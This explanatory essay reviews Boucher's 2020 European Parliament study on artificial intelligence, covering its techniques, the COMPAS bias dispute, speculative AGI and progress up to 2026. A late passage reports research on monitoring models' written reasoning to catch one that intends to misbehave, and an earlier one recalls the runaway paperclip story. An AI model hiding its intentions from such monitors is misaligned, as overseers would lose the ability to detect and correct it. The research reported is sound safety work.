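# Philip Boucher's 2020 European Parliament study of artificial intelligence

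## Where the study came from and what it set out to do

In June 2020 the European Parliament's research service published *Artificial intelligence*, a study by Philip Boucher, a member of its staff. Boucher explains the main techniques to legislators with almost no mathematics, and separates the problems AI was already causing from those it might cause in the future. He also lists more than 100 measures that could be taken in response, without recommending any of them.

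### Who wrote it, and for whom

The European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS) belongs to the Parliament's secretariat and prepares background material for members and their staff. Boucher worked in its Scientific Foresight Unit, which serves a panel of members called the Panel for the Future of Science and Technology. The panel is still known as STOA, from its earlier name, "Science and Technology Options Assessment".

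STOA dates from 1987. Its members come from the Parliament's permanent committees and decide which projects it takes on, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry, *Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA)*. In the term when Boucher wrote, the panel had a bureau of four and 21 other members, and Kuljanic and Millar (2019) say its job was to provide timely assessments of scientific and technical trends for committees, members and staff. The present panel has 27 members, who also help to identify the best policy options, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024). Boucher's study, by contrast, does not rank its options.

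According to the disclaimer on the imprint page, Boucher alone is responsible for the content, and none of the opinions represent an official position of the Parliament. The study is one official's briefing to the politicians he works for, so it is wrong to quote it as "the European Parliament's view". Boucher mentions in section 2.2.6 that he trained as an AI programmer, and that in 2005 his teachers still presented image and speech recognition as a matter of writing down experts' rules by hand.

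EPTA's *Artificial intelligence*, an entry in the project database of Europe's parliamentary technology-assessment bodies, dates the work from March to June 2020. The study came out between 18 June, the date of a Parliament decision it cites, and 26 June, the date of the blog post that launched it (Boucher, 2020, *New STOA study on artificial intelligence*). Four months is a short time for 60 pages of text and 86 footnotes, but Boucher already had something to build on.

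### The workshop, the collection and the two briefings

STOA had been working on AI for some years. Kuljanic and Lipp (2020), in *Artificial intelligence is revolutionising our future*, count more than 20 publications in the two years to July 2020. They also mention a 2016 project on the ethics of cyber-physical systems (machines such as robots, in which software controls physical parts), which contributed to the Parliament's resolution of February 2017 on civil law rules for robotics. María Teresa Giménez Barbat, a Spanish liberal member, later recalled that many of her colleagues had come across phrases like "electronic personality" in that resolution, possibly for the first time. She asked STOA to hold an event with experts.

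The event took place in Brussels on 19 October 2017. Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, opened it with a lecture on long-run measures of human wellbeing, which he thinks give every reason for optimism about the future in general. Four speakers then discussed whether it is rational to be optimistic about AI, the question the European Parliamentary Research Service (2017) had announced for the day. Boucher co-wrote the workshop report and, in March 2018, edited a collection of papers by the same four speakers, *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* (2018).

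Their positions, as they appear in the workshop report by Boucher and Lawrie (2017), *Is it rational to be optimistic about artificial intelligence?*, and in the collection's Spanish edition, Bentley, Brundage and colleagues (2018), *¿Debemos temer a la inteligencia artificial?*, were these:

- Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, held that intelligence grows only under pressure from hard and varied problems, so that an AI becomes as clever as people force it to be and cannot run away from them.
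- Miles Brundage, a policy researcher then at Oxford, made a case for conditional optimism: AI has no end of malicious uses, but if certain conditions come together people can expect a great deal of good from it.
- Olle Häggström, a statistician at Chalmers University in Sweden, argued that the chance of serious harm may be small, and that people understand it poorly, but that the harm would be grave enough to demand attention anyway.
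- Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at Mainz, wanted to replace the choice between optimism and pessimism with risk management, including a global code of ethics, so that research on artificial consciousness would not simply move to countries with fewer scruples.

These four opinions differ in substance. Bentley calls the existential threat a myth and names Häggström as someone who believes in it. In her foreword, Giménez Barbat leans towards Bentley's view and tells legislators not to make laws against problems that do not exist. Boucher takes neither side in his introduction. He repeats a line from the workshop report that any single rational position would be "more nuanced than unbridled optimism or crippling fear", which is hard to disagree with but does not settle anything between Bentley and Häggström.

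Some of this material reappears in the 2020 study. Boucher credits Häggström's chapter for the story of an AI that takes an order to make paperclips much too far. Metzinger's worry about research moving abroad returns in the passages on moratoriums, and Bentley's point about pressure resembles one in section 2.3.4, that the abilities of simulated creatures depend on the problems they face. The study also keeps the practice of presenting views side by side without judging between them.

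The study draws most directly on two briefings that Boucher published in March 2019. The ten-page *How artificial intelligence works* (2019) already sorts the techniques into symbolic AI, data-driven AI and possible future AI. The eight-page *Why artificial intelligence matters* (2019) already divides present challenges from speculative ones. Work on the second briefing began in October 2018, according to EPTA's project record, also titled *Why artificial intelligence matters*. The study reuses much of the briefings' wording with small changes. For example, the neural network that played backgammon in 2019 recognises cats in 2020, and the study adds fog to the analogy of a lost hiker that illustrates a training method.

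### What changed between 2019 and 2020

The text began as an explainer, and the largest change from the two briefings is the addition of a chapter on policy options. It fills 28 of the study's 60 pages, almost as many as the chapters on techniques and impacts combined.

The list of present challenges grew from eight to eleven. The additions are the difficulty of telling fact from fiction, the fit between AI and social values, and the unequal spread of burdens and benefits, including the position of people who work through online platforms. Boucher also adopted a formal definition of AI, which the briefings had lacked.

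The 2020 study leaves out Boucher's 2019 discussion of three futures for work, and this omission is more interesting than the additions. In the first future, machines take the jobs and most people grow poor. In the second, machines take the jobs and everyone lives well without working. In the third, jobs change, as they have since the industrial revolution, and better ones replace those that go. Politicians tend to find this last forecast comfortable, but Boucher wrote that it had no serious empirical basis and was "no less fanciful" than the others.

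The study has no such remark. Section 3.2.4 keeps the two dramatic futures and a mixture of them, leaves out the scenario in which jobs change, and ends with the mild expectation that AI will affect workers differently according to their skills, sector, location and ability to retrain. This is close to the view Boucher had dismissed. Section 4.3.1 goes further and proposes transferable skills for job markets that people expect to change more often, mid-career retraining, and support for new kinds of job as they emerge.

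Boucher gives no reason for the cut. The most likely one is that a chapter offering retraining would be awkward beside a page describing the premise of retraining as fanciful. The cut is still a loss, because the remark applied the same standard to a reassuring forecast as to the alarming ones, and readers in a parliament probably needed that more than most.

### The political moment

The study reached members before the EU had drafted the AI Act, the general law on AI that it eventually adopted. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, had issued a communication on AI in April 2018 and a white paper in February 2020, subtitled "A European approach to excellence and trust". It was considering heavier duties for high-risk uses and working out how to define "high risk" based on both the application and the sector. The Commission had promised legislation on the human and ethical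 side of AI in its work programme, and section 4.1 of the study gives late 2020 as the expected date for a proposal.

The Commission was still gathering responses to the white paper when Boucher wrote the study, and the consultation had just closed when he published his launch post on 26 June. On 18 June the Parliament voted to set up a twelve-month special committee on artificial intelligence in a digital age. Five standing committees already had AI on their agendas. The Parliament and the Commission openly disagreed about whether the EU needed an agency to deal with the technology. The Parliament had called for one in resolutions in 2017 and 2019, and the Commission had replied that it saw no need for it.

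Boucher was writing for members of the European Parliament who would soon have to vote on an AI law that nobody had drafted. A wide list of possibilities makes some sense for such readers, because even the basic choice between special rules for AI and general rules that happen to cover it was still open. But the list has over 100 items and doesn't rank them, which leaves politicians with the hard task of deciding among them.

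Boucher wrote the study during the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, and STOA's staff differed somewhat on what the crisis showed about AI. In section 4.2.7, Boucher used it as an example of how people exaggerate what AI can do. A week after the launch, Kuljanic and Lipp cited it to show how AI can provide an immediate response.

### One word for too many things

Chapter 1 takes its definition of AI from the Commission's 2018 communication, which describes "systems that display intelligent behaviour by analysing their environment and taking action", with some autonomy, "to achieve specific goals". Boucher says he chose this definition because it is easy to follow and typical of its time, and because there was no need for another.

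The definition doesn't specify a method. A program qualifies if it behaves intelligently, however it works inside, and Boucher admits that "intelligent" is open to interpretation. This makes the definition very broad. In section 2.1 he names thermostats among the uses of symbolic AI, and a thermostat roughly fits the definition because it reads the temperature and switches the heating on automatically to achieve a goal. A superintelligence would also fit, though nobody has built one.

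Boucher complains that people use the single term "AI" for tools already in wide use, tools under development, and machines that may never exist. People assessing AI's impact therefore find different benefits and dangers depending on which of these they consider, and AI comes out as "high risk, low risk and everything in-between". Boucher had already used that phrase in a 2019 briefing to explain why the subject attracts controversy, but in the study he presents the ambiguity as a problem for policy. Two people can disagree about whether AI is dangerous and both be right, if one is thinking of an expert system that gives advice (a program that follows rules written by specialists) and the other of an algorithm that decides on its own who gets a loan.

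Boucher's complaint about how broadly the term "AI" is used is fair, and it matters most for lawmakers, who have to specify what a law covers. But his own definition is just as broad, so it doesn't solve the problem. He relies instead on the structure of the study to distinguish one kind of AI from another.

That plan starts with three "waves" of technique, which take up 16 pages:

- Symbolic AI, the first wave, consists of programs that follow rules set down by human experts. It was the main approach from the 1950s to the 1990s.
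- Machine learning, the second wave, covers methods by which a program improves by adjusting itself to data or feedback. These came into wide use after the turn of the century.
- Speculative AI, the third wave, takes in whatever did not exist in 2020 and might never exist. It stretches from programs that can explain their own decisions to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which Boucher defines as AI that shows intelligence across a wide range of contexts and problems.

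He calls everything in the first two waves narrow AI, because it behaves intelligently only in particular tasks.

The scheme is a rough history of AI. Boucher himself points out that symbolic AI is still in use and that the ideas behind machine learning are just as old. The third wave covers everything left over from the first two, and some of it doesn't belong there. It includes autonomous weapons, although Boucher writes on the same page that they were already technically feasible in 2020, and he discusses them again among present challenges. The scheme works better for sorting claims in a debate, because a member who hears a claim about AI can ask which wave it concerns, and so whether it is about something that exists. However, the boundary between the second and third waves depends on the date, and Boucher drew it in June 2020.

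Chapter 3 also separates existing AI from speculative AI. It covers eleven challenges of existing AI, ranging from underuse to overuse, and then speculative challenges under six headings, such as runaway AI and the end of employment. Chapter 4 groups the options by whether they work mainly through regulation and the economy, through the technology itself, or through society and ethics, with seven themes in each group. Boucher presents them as a range of possible actions that readers can adapt to particular cases, and says explicitly that they are not a set of recommendations.

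The last chapter is a single page with five messages: language matters, algorithms are subjective, AI is not an end in itself, AI might fall short of its promises, and Europe needs to run its own AI race.

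## How it explained the AI of 2020 and the problems it raised

Boucher traces several of the problems AI was causing in 2020 to how the techniques work. A program that follows an expert's rules goes wrong in different ways from one that derives its own rules from data. Sections 2.1 and 2.2 of the study describe the two kinds of program, and section 3.1 describes the problems.

### Rules from an expert

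The study illustrates symbolic AI with an imaginary computer doctor. A medical expert writes instructions in an "if-then-else" format and the computer follows them step by step. In the basic version, every condition is either true or false. The simplest test for a fever is whether the thermometer reads above 37 °C. Under that rule, a patient at 37.1 °C has a fever and a patient at 36.9 °C does not, though a sensible doctor would not treat the two differently on that basis.

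Fuzzy logic lets a program handle borderline cases by giving "this patient has a fever" a truth value anywhere between 0 and 1, which can also depend on the patient's age or the time of day. The study's summary describes these values as levels of confidence, which is a little misleading. A value of 0.4 means that the patient fits the category "feverish" to a moderate degree, which is how section 2.1.2 puts it. It does not mean a 40% chance of fever. Engineers have used the method in cameras that adjust their own settings and in programs that trade shares.

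Rules of this kind work well for calculating tax, because the law fixes them for the year and the quantities are exact. If the program gets an answer wrong, a person can find the faulty rule and correct it. Medicine lacks these advantages. Boucher thinks that even millions of rules could not capture what a doctor knows, and medical knowledge keeps changing while programmers write the rules. Fuzzy logic doesn't help much here, since it removes the sharp cutoff at 37 °C but still needs an expert to write every rule.

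Symbolic AI had similar problems with images. To find a cat, a program searched pixel by pixel for lines that looked like edges, built outlines from them and compared the outlines with templates of cats. Such programs were hard to write and worked poorly on new images.

### Rules from data

A neural network can do the same job without templates. The network in section 2.2.1 takes in the pixels of a picture at its input layer. Each neuron in the next layer combines the signals that reach it into one signal and passes it on, until the output layer classifies the picture as cat or no cat. Boucher does not explain in the study how a neuron combines signals, but he did in his 2019 briefing, where he wrote that it might multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. It is a pity that he cut this, because training works by changing the weights.

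In "deep" learning, the network has at least two hidden layers, which are the layers between input and output. Boucher mentions Google image classifiers with up to 30. The first layers detect edges and corners, the middle ones detect shapes, and the last ones combine the shapes to interpret the picture.

To train the network, an engineer needs labelled data, such as pictures that somebody has marked as containing a cat or not. The error is the difference between the network's answer and the label. Back propagation works backwards from the error at the output layer through the hidden layers, and the program adjusts the neurons to reduce the error. To explain how the program chooses the adjustment, Boucher imagines a landscape in which every point is a possible network and the height of the ground is that network's error. Gradient descent is like a hiker on this landscape in thick fog, who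 can see one metre in each direction, takes the steepest way down, and then looks around again.

This is a good picture, but Boucher takes it too literally. He writes that the program calculates the error of a few neighbouring networks and moves to the best of them. Gradient descent instead uses calculus to compute the slope at the current point, and back propagation finds that slope for every weight in a single backward pass. In a network with a million weights, testing a small change to each one would take a million trials per step, and nobody could train a large network that way. The 2019 briefing was half right, because it introduced calculus in one paragraph but went back to describing tests of small changes in the next.

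This example uses a single weight, w, and numbers that are not from the study. Suppose the error is (w − 3)², which is smallest at w = 3, and training starts at w = 0, where the error is 9. The slope is 2(w − 3), which is −6 at the start. Each training step multiplies the slope by a number called the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weight.

- With a learning rate of 0.1, w moves from 0 to 0.6 and the error falls from 9 to 5.76. Another step takes w to 1.08 and the error to about 3.69.
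- With a learning rate of 1.1, w jumps to 6.6, far beyond the target, and the error rises to 12.96. Another step throws w back to −1.32 and the error is then about 18.66.

Boucher compares a fast learning rate to a hiker who runs through the fog and might miss important features. A fast enough rate can do worse, increasing the model's error with every step.

Even a careful hiker can get stuck in a ditch partway down the mountain, where every small step leads up. The ditch represents a local optimum, a network that no small change improves even though better networks exist. The study's remedy is to repeat the training from different starting points and with different data. According to a footnote, the real landscape has millions of dimensions. With that many, ditches are probably less of a worry than in the drawing, because a point is a trap only if the ground rises in every direction.

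The network may also memorise its training pictures and learn nothing it can apply to new ones. Engineers therefore hold back some of the labelled data and use it only for testing. This catches memorising but not every kind of false success. Boucher describes a program that scored well at telling wolves from dogs by checking for snow in the picture. Testing it on pictures from the same collection would miss the fault, because the wolves in them would be standing in snow too. Training reinforces any pattern that lowers the error, even one a person would consider irrelevant, and the study's argument about bias depends on this.

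### The hundred chess players

Section 2.2.3 describes a way of training networks without labelled data. An engineer creates 100 random networks and makes them play chess against each other. They all play badly, but some lose less than others. The engineer deletes the worst, combines layers from the better ones, adds random mutations and starts the next round. The play improves over many generations.

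Boucher says that this works without human expertise and even without access to the rules. He qualifies the second claim two pages later, where he says that the engineer has to turn the board into signals and deal with illegal moves. Somebody therefore has to program the rules, even if the networks never receive them.

He adds that evolved players can find strategies that no human has thought of, and cites a documentary about AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. But AlphaGo was not evolved. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained its networks on games by human experts and then by reinforcement learning, in which the program played against itself and learned from the results. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned through self-play instead of from game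 databases, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains. Boucher's example therefore credits evolutionary methods with the most famous success of reinforcement learning, and obscures how much AlphaGo owed to human players. He does discuss reinforcement learning on the next page, with self-driving cars as the example.

The rest of section 2.2 covers uses such as spam filters, translation and fake videos. It says nothing about transformers or large language models.

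### Four ways of not knowing

An engineer can show how a chess-playing network's structure determined a move, but often can't say why that structure produces good moves. Boucher calls this the lack of explainability, the first of four "transparency challenges" in section 3.1.2. The computer doctor didn't have this problem, because anyone could read the rule it used.

The second challenge is deliberate. A shop can use machine learning to estimate how much each customer is willing to pay, set a high shelf price and send each customer a personal discount that lowers the price to that estimate. Customers see the shelf price and their own discount, but not the discounts other people receive. Political campaigns can tailor their promises in the same way. The third challenge is that people may not know whether a machine is chatting with them or processing their loan application. Conversely, some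 firms hire people to do work and pretend that an algorithm did it. The fourth challenge concerns the purposes of AI development as a whole. Campaigns for public acceptance talk about health but not about surveillance and weapons, even where everyone in the field expects those uses.

Separating these was sensible, since people often complain about "black boxes" as if there were only one kind. The opacity of networks comes from the method, but secret prices, undisclosed chatbots and one-sided publicity come from decisions by companies and governments, and would continue even if researchers could fully explain every network.

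### Bias, and the reoffending case

An engineer can build bias into a program by hand without meaning to. In the example in section 3.1.5, a rule-based program scores job applicants only on education and experience. If nobody writes a rule for maternity leave or foreign qualifications, the program will mark down women and foreigners.

Machine learning can also introduce bias, because a program that learns from an employer's past choices will learn the employer's prejudices too, since copying them lowers its error. Deleting ethnicity from the data doesn't solve this, because languages, postcodes and schools can serve as proxies for it. Like the program that identified wolves by the snow behind them, this one relies on a pattern in its data, but here people miss out on jobs as a result. Unbalanced data can also make a program less reliable for some users. Boucher points to face and voice recognition,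 which worked best for white men.

His main evidence is "one well-documented case" of an algorithm that was supposed to make parole decisions more objective, but discriminated inaccurately and disproportionately against black inmates. He does not name the tool. His source, O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*, discusses a questionnaire called LSI–R, which asks prisoners when they were first involved with the police and whether their friends and relatives have criminal records. O'Neil reports that young black and Latino men made up 4.7% of New York's population but 40.6% of police stop-and-frisk checks, and that over 90% of the people stopped were innocent. Asking about early contact with the police is therefore close to asking about race.

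The best-known figures come from a different tool, COMPAS, and from defendants awaiting trial, not from parole. In 2016 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, compared COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, with arrests over the following two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives these results for 7,214 people, counting a medium or high score as "higher risk":

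| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, but had a higher-risk score | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Reoffended, but had a low-risk score | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of higher-risk people who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

The first two rows look damning because COMPAS wrongly marked black defendants as dangerous almost twice as often as white ones, and made the opposite mistake more often with white defendants. ProPublica reported that the tool's 137 questions don't include race but do include whether a parent ever went to jail.

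Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, responded by citing the figures in the third row. It argued that a higher-risk score meant nearly the same thing for both groups, because similar shares of the people who received one went on to reoffend. According to Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*, the company would not share its calculations, which it called proprietary. This opacity was deliberate, and it would have prevented defendants from seeing how their scores were calculated even if the formula was simple.

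*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica had mistakenly kept 998 reoffenders in its data who lacked a full two-year follow-up. Correcting this lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and also lowers the figures in the third row. It barely changes the first two rows, so the accusation still holds.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that both sides were right, and the mathematics bears this out. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the quantities are tied together:

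false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − false negative rate)

Here p is the base rate, meaning the share of a group that reoffends, and v is the share of people scored as higher-risk who reoffend. The false positive rate is the first row of the table and the false negative rate is the second. In ProPublica's data the base rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones. If a score had a v of 60% and a false negative rate of 35% for both groups, the formula would give false positive rates of about 45% for black defendants and 28% for white ones. This gap arises without anyone treating the groups differently, because their base rates differ.

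Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for calibration, the requirement that among people with a score of 30%, for example, about 30% reoffend in each group. Suppose reoffenders have the same average score x in both groups, and everyone else has the same average score y. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so px + (1 − p)y = p, or p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y. If this holds for two different values of p, then x must be 1 and y must be 0, which means the score predicts perfectly. An imperfect score therefore can't satisfy both calibration and equal average scores when the base rates differ. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to human judges.

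Later work has added to this account without overturning it. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, measured the total amount by which a score must fall short on fairness, and found that it shrinks as the score becomes more accurate. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that equal error rates and equal predictive value can both hold if people change their behaviour in response to the rule. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, proved that passing any finite list of fairness tests does not guarantee that a program is fair.

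The reoffending case supports Boucher less directly than he suggests. Unequal error rates alone do not show that COMPAS learned a prejudice through proxies, since a score without proxies would also produce a gap. But "reoffended" here means "was arrested again". If the police stop one group far more often than another, the record is skewed before any program learns from it. Neither ProPublica's test nor Northpointe's could detect this, because both used arrests to measure reoffending.

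Boucher also says that algorithms cannot be objective because they acquire a "worldview" in training. A better reason, illustrated by the COMPAS dispute, is that somebody has to decide which errors to equalise. The right decision depends on how the score is used. If a higher-risk label adds a year to a sentence, Chouldechova's analysis implies that black defendants who would not reoffend serve, on average, about two and a half months more than white defendants who would not. In Rhode Island, O'Neil notes, a high LSI–R score was used only to put prisoners forward for programmes to reduce reoffending, and a false alarm there may even help the prisoner.

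### Data and market power

The study also bases its argument about competition on the need for data. When users mark an email as spam, they give the provider labelled data. A provider with more users gets more labels and builds a better filter, which attracts more users. Boucher concludes in section 3.1.9 that market dominance is a cause of further dominance.

Boucher adds that people who leave a social network lose access to everyone on it. This would also be true of a network that used no AI, so it strengthens the case against large platforms more than the case about machine learning. The data argument depends on how much each extra user's data still improves the service. The study gives market shares but does not measure this. It also raises a worry more specific to AI, that pricing programs could learn to collude without the knowledge of the firms using them.

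### Too little and too much

Underuse means missing out on AI's potential benefits. It can be inadvertent, for example when fragmented markets and strict data protection leave European developers with less data. It can also be deliberate, as when governments limit AI in medicine, courts or the military. Such limits may prevent mistakes and build confidence, or they may give up benefits for no good reason. Boucher admits that it is not always clear, even in hindsight, which decisions led to underuse or what benefits were lost. Critics can therefore easily accuse almost any restriction of causing underuse, and the accusation is hard to refute.

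The study also lists six challenges that depend less on how the programs learn: public acceptance, fake media, AI's fit with social values, informed consent to data use, military uses, and the unequal spread of costs and benefits.

Overuse is easier to identify. One form is giving AI a task it does badly, such as Boucher's example of predicting individual outcomes in complex social systems. Reoffending scores fit this description well. In ProPublica's table, COMPAS classified about 65% of defendants correctly. By Barenstein's corrected count, a person who predicted that nobody would reoffend would have been right 64% of the time. This comparison somewhat understates the scores' value, because people with high scores were 3.5 times as likely to reoffend as people with low ones, but the scores are still a weak basis for decisions about a person's liberty.

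The other form of overuse involves tools that work well. People come to trust a program that is usually right, and Boucher cites experiments in which they reversed their own correct decisions to match a system's incorrect ones. This automation bias gives an advisory tool more power than its designers intended. People who rely on such a tool also get less practice, so they become worse at noticing its mistakes. The study mentions several aircraft crashes in which this kind of reliance was a major factor. A judge is formally free to ignore a risk score, but one who ignores a high score and releases someone who reoffends will have far more to explain than one who followed it.

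## The possible futures it described, and what had happened by the end of 2026

Sections 2.3 and 3.2 of the study discuss AI that, in Boucher's view, did not exist in June 2020. They cover how people might build far more capable machines and what those machines might do to society. Boucher uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for AI that is not limited to particular tasks, and "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) for AI with more general intelligence than a typical human. The "singularity" is the moment when AI can produce still more intelligent AI and its development escapes human control.

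### Why AGI seemed far off

Boucher's central claim is that AGI was "not possible with current technology" and would need at least one paradigm shift. Section 2.3.7 gives four reasons: AI did not understand the world, was not creative, needed much more information than a person to learn something, and transferred its abilities poorly from one task to others.

Boucher argues for the first two in section 2.2. A program that records which words appear in similar contexts can calculate that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen", but it doesn't understand what a monarchy is. On creativity, he points out that computers follow exact instructions and can't make up a random number, so engineers time keystrokes or photograph lava lamps to get one. This argument is weaker, because where a program gets its random numbers has little to do with whether it can produce a new idea.

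Boucher takes his dates from a survey that Müller and Bostrom conducted in 2012 and 2013 and published in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked when a machine would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Boucher reports a 50% chance by around 2045, a 90% chance by 2075, and superintelligence some 30 years later. The survey's overall median for the 50% chance was actually 2040, and the medians of its four groups ranged from 2040 to 2050. The 30-year figure comes from a median estimate of a 75% chance that superintelligence would follow within that time.

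The survey is weak evidence. Only 170 of 549 people replied, and two of the four groups came from conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. They themselves warn that such predictions tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, regardless of when they are made. Boucher adds that Bostrom may be too optimistic about the speed of progress, but then mentions Bostrom's 2014 suggestion that a program might beat the world Go champion within a decade, which happened in less than three years.

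### Learning from a few examples

Section 2.3.1 describes a future program that could use extensive information about animals to recognise an unfamiliar one from other angles after processing two or three photos of it. Boucher thought combining expert rules with neural networks might make this possible.

OpenAI had already shown something close to it with a different method. In May 2020, a month before the study came out, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, a network that continues a piece of text. GPT-3 is a transformer, a design from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017).

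A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes three lists of numbers for each: a query, a key and a value. It then compares each token's query with the keys of other tokens to decide how much each of them matters. *From Cognition to Computation* (2024) describes this "self-attention" as computing the relationships between all pairs of elements in a sequence. The formula is

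Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1.

In the sentence "The dog chased the cat because it was hungry", suppose the query for "it" scores 2 against "dog", 1 against "cat" and 0 against "because", ignoring the other words. Softmax turns these scores into weights of 67%, 24% and 9%, so the new representation of "it" is mostly the value for "dog", with some "cat" mixed in. GPT-3 repeats this kind of step through 96 layers, predicts the next token, adds it to the text and starts again. When a transformer generates text, each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

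Boucher calls predictive text on phones "quite simple", since it links each word to others that commonly follow. GPT-3 also predicts the next word, but it uses 175 billion adjustable weights and up to 2,048 tokens of context, and at that size it can do much more than finish sentences. A user can enter worked examples, such as English phrases with French translations, followed by a new phrase to translate, and GPT-3 continues the pattern without changing its weights. Brown and colleagues typically gave it 10 to 100 examples, but also tested it with one or none. The usual method was to retrain a model for every new task on thousands of examples or more.

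On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. The last score was the highest of any model answering from memory, including retrained ones. GPT-3 did poorly on some reading tests and at judging whether one statement follows from another.

GPT-3 doesn't fully match Boucher's example, which was about pictures. It also needed a vast amount of text before it could learn anything from ten examples, so people still learned from less data. Brown and colleagues leave open whether it learns a new task from the examples or recognises one it has already met in training. Still, it used wide general knowledge to manage with very few examples, and OpenAI achieved this mainly by making an existing design larger. It would be harsh to blame Boucher for missing a month-old paper, but he also doesn't mention the transformer,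 which was three years old.

### Explaining what a network does

Boucher hoped that the same future programs would be as easy to explain as expert systems. That had not happened by the end of 2026, although researchers had made some progress in understanding how networks work inside. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job. But knowing what each neuron does is far from having a rule that a judge or patient could read.

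Many newer models also write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) say that monitoring this reasoning could help catch a model that intends to misbehave, but warn that the method misses some cases and may be fragile. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tested new models for the UK's AI Security Institute and found that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

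### Quantum computers

Boucher writes that a quantum computer looking for a one-in-a-trillion combination can check every possibility at once, "in a single operation". This is a common mistake. Forty quantum bits, or qubits, can represent about a trillion combinations, but measuring them gives only one at random, with a one-in-a-trillion chance that it is the right one.

Grover's algorithm, the standard method for quantum search, raises that chance step by step. With N possibilities, the probability of measuring the right answer after k steps is

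sin²((2k + 1)θ), where sin θ = 1/√N

For four possibilities, θ is 30°, so a single step gives a probability of sin² 90° = 1, and Boucher's description is correct. For a trillion, θ is about a millionth of a radian, and the probability gets close to 1 only after about (π/4)√N steps, or roughly 785,000. That is still far fewer than the 500 billion checks an ordinary computer would need on average. But no quantum method can do much better than Grover's unless the problem has some structure to exploit.

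Boucher expected useful and reliable quantum computers to remain unavailable for at least a decade. That period runs until at least 2030, so it is too early to judge the forecast. The language models of 2026 run on ordinary chips and do not depend on quantum computing.

### Evolution, robots and brains

The study describes another route to superintelligence, in which many species of neural network evolve in a huge simulated world. The simulation could select for intelligence alone and skip ageing, flight and other distractions. Boucher doubts that the result would be very useful to people, because creatures without human bodies or needs might never face human problems. It also seems to him that human intelligence requires growing up in human society.

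Nobody has evolved a general intelligence this way. Part of Boucher's objection doesn't apply to language models, because they learn from human writing and so start with human problems. Evolutionary methods are still used for narrower tasks. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, has language models propose changes to a program and keeps the versions that score best.

Brain emulation would copy a human brain into a computer, which means simulating about 86 billion neurons and 150 trillion connections in real time. Boucher notes that the EU's Human Brain Project had made some progress with mouse brains, but its models were incomplete and ran slowly. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons, roughly one for every 600,000 in a human brain. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of how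 the connections behave. In Müller and Bostrom's survey of experts, 46% of the AGI conference group picked brain emulation as a promising approach, but none of the most-cited AI researchers did.

Boucher treats robotics more as a complement to AI than as a route to AGI, and says robotics could help with manufacturing and building better computers. He mentions "wetware", which uses biological material as a component, only as a distant possibility.

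### How far the existing methods went

Boucher's four reasons can now be compared with six years of progress. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) put the best models at around 50 minutes in March 2025, and found that the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace it would have reached six hours by November 2026. Instead, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months.

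The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

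A 27-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do any job for 27 hours. Most of METR's tasks involve software, and a computer can check the answers. Developers improve models by rewarding correct results, which works best on tasks like these. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard expected of an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with the companies' own data on everyday work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

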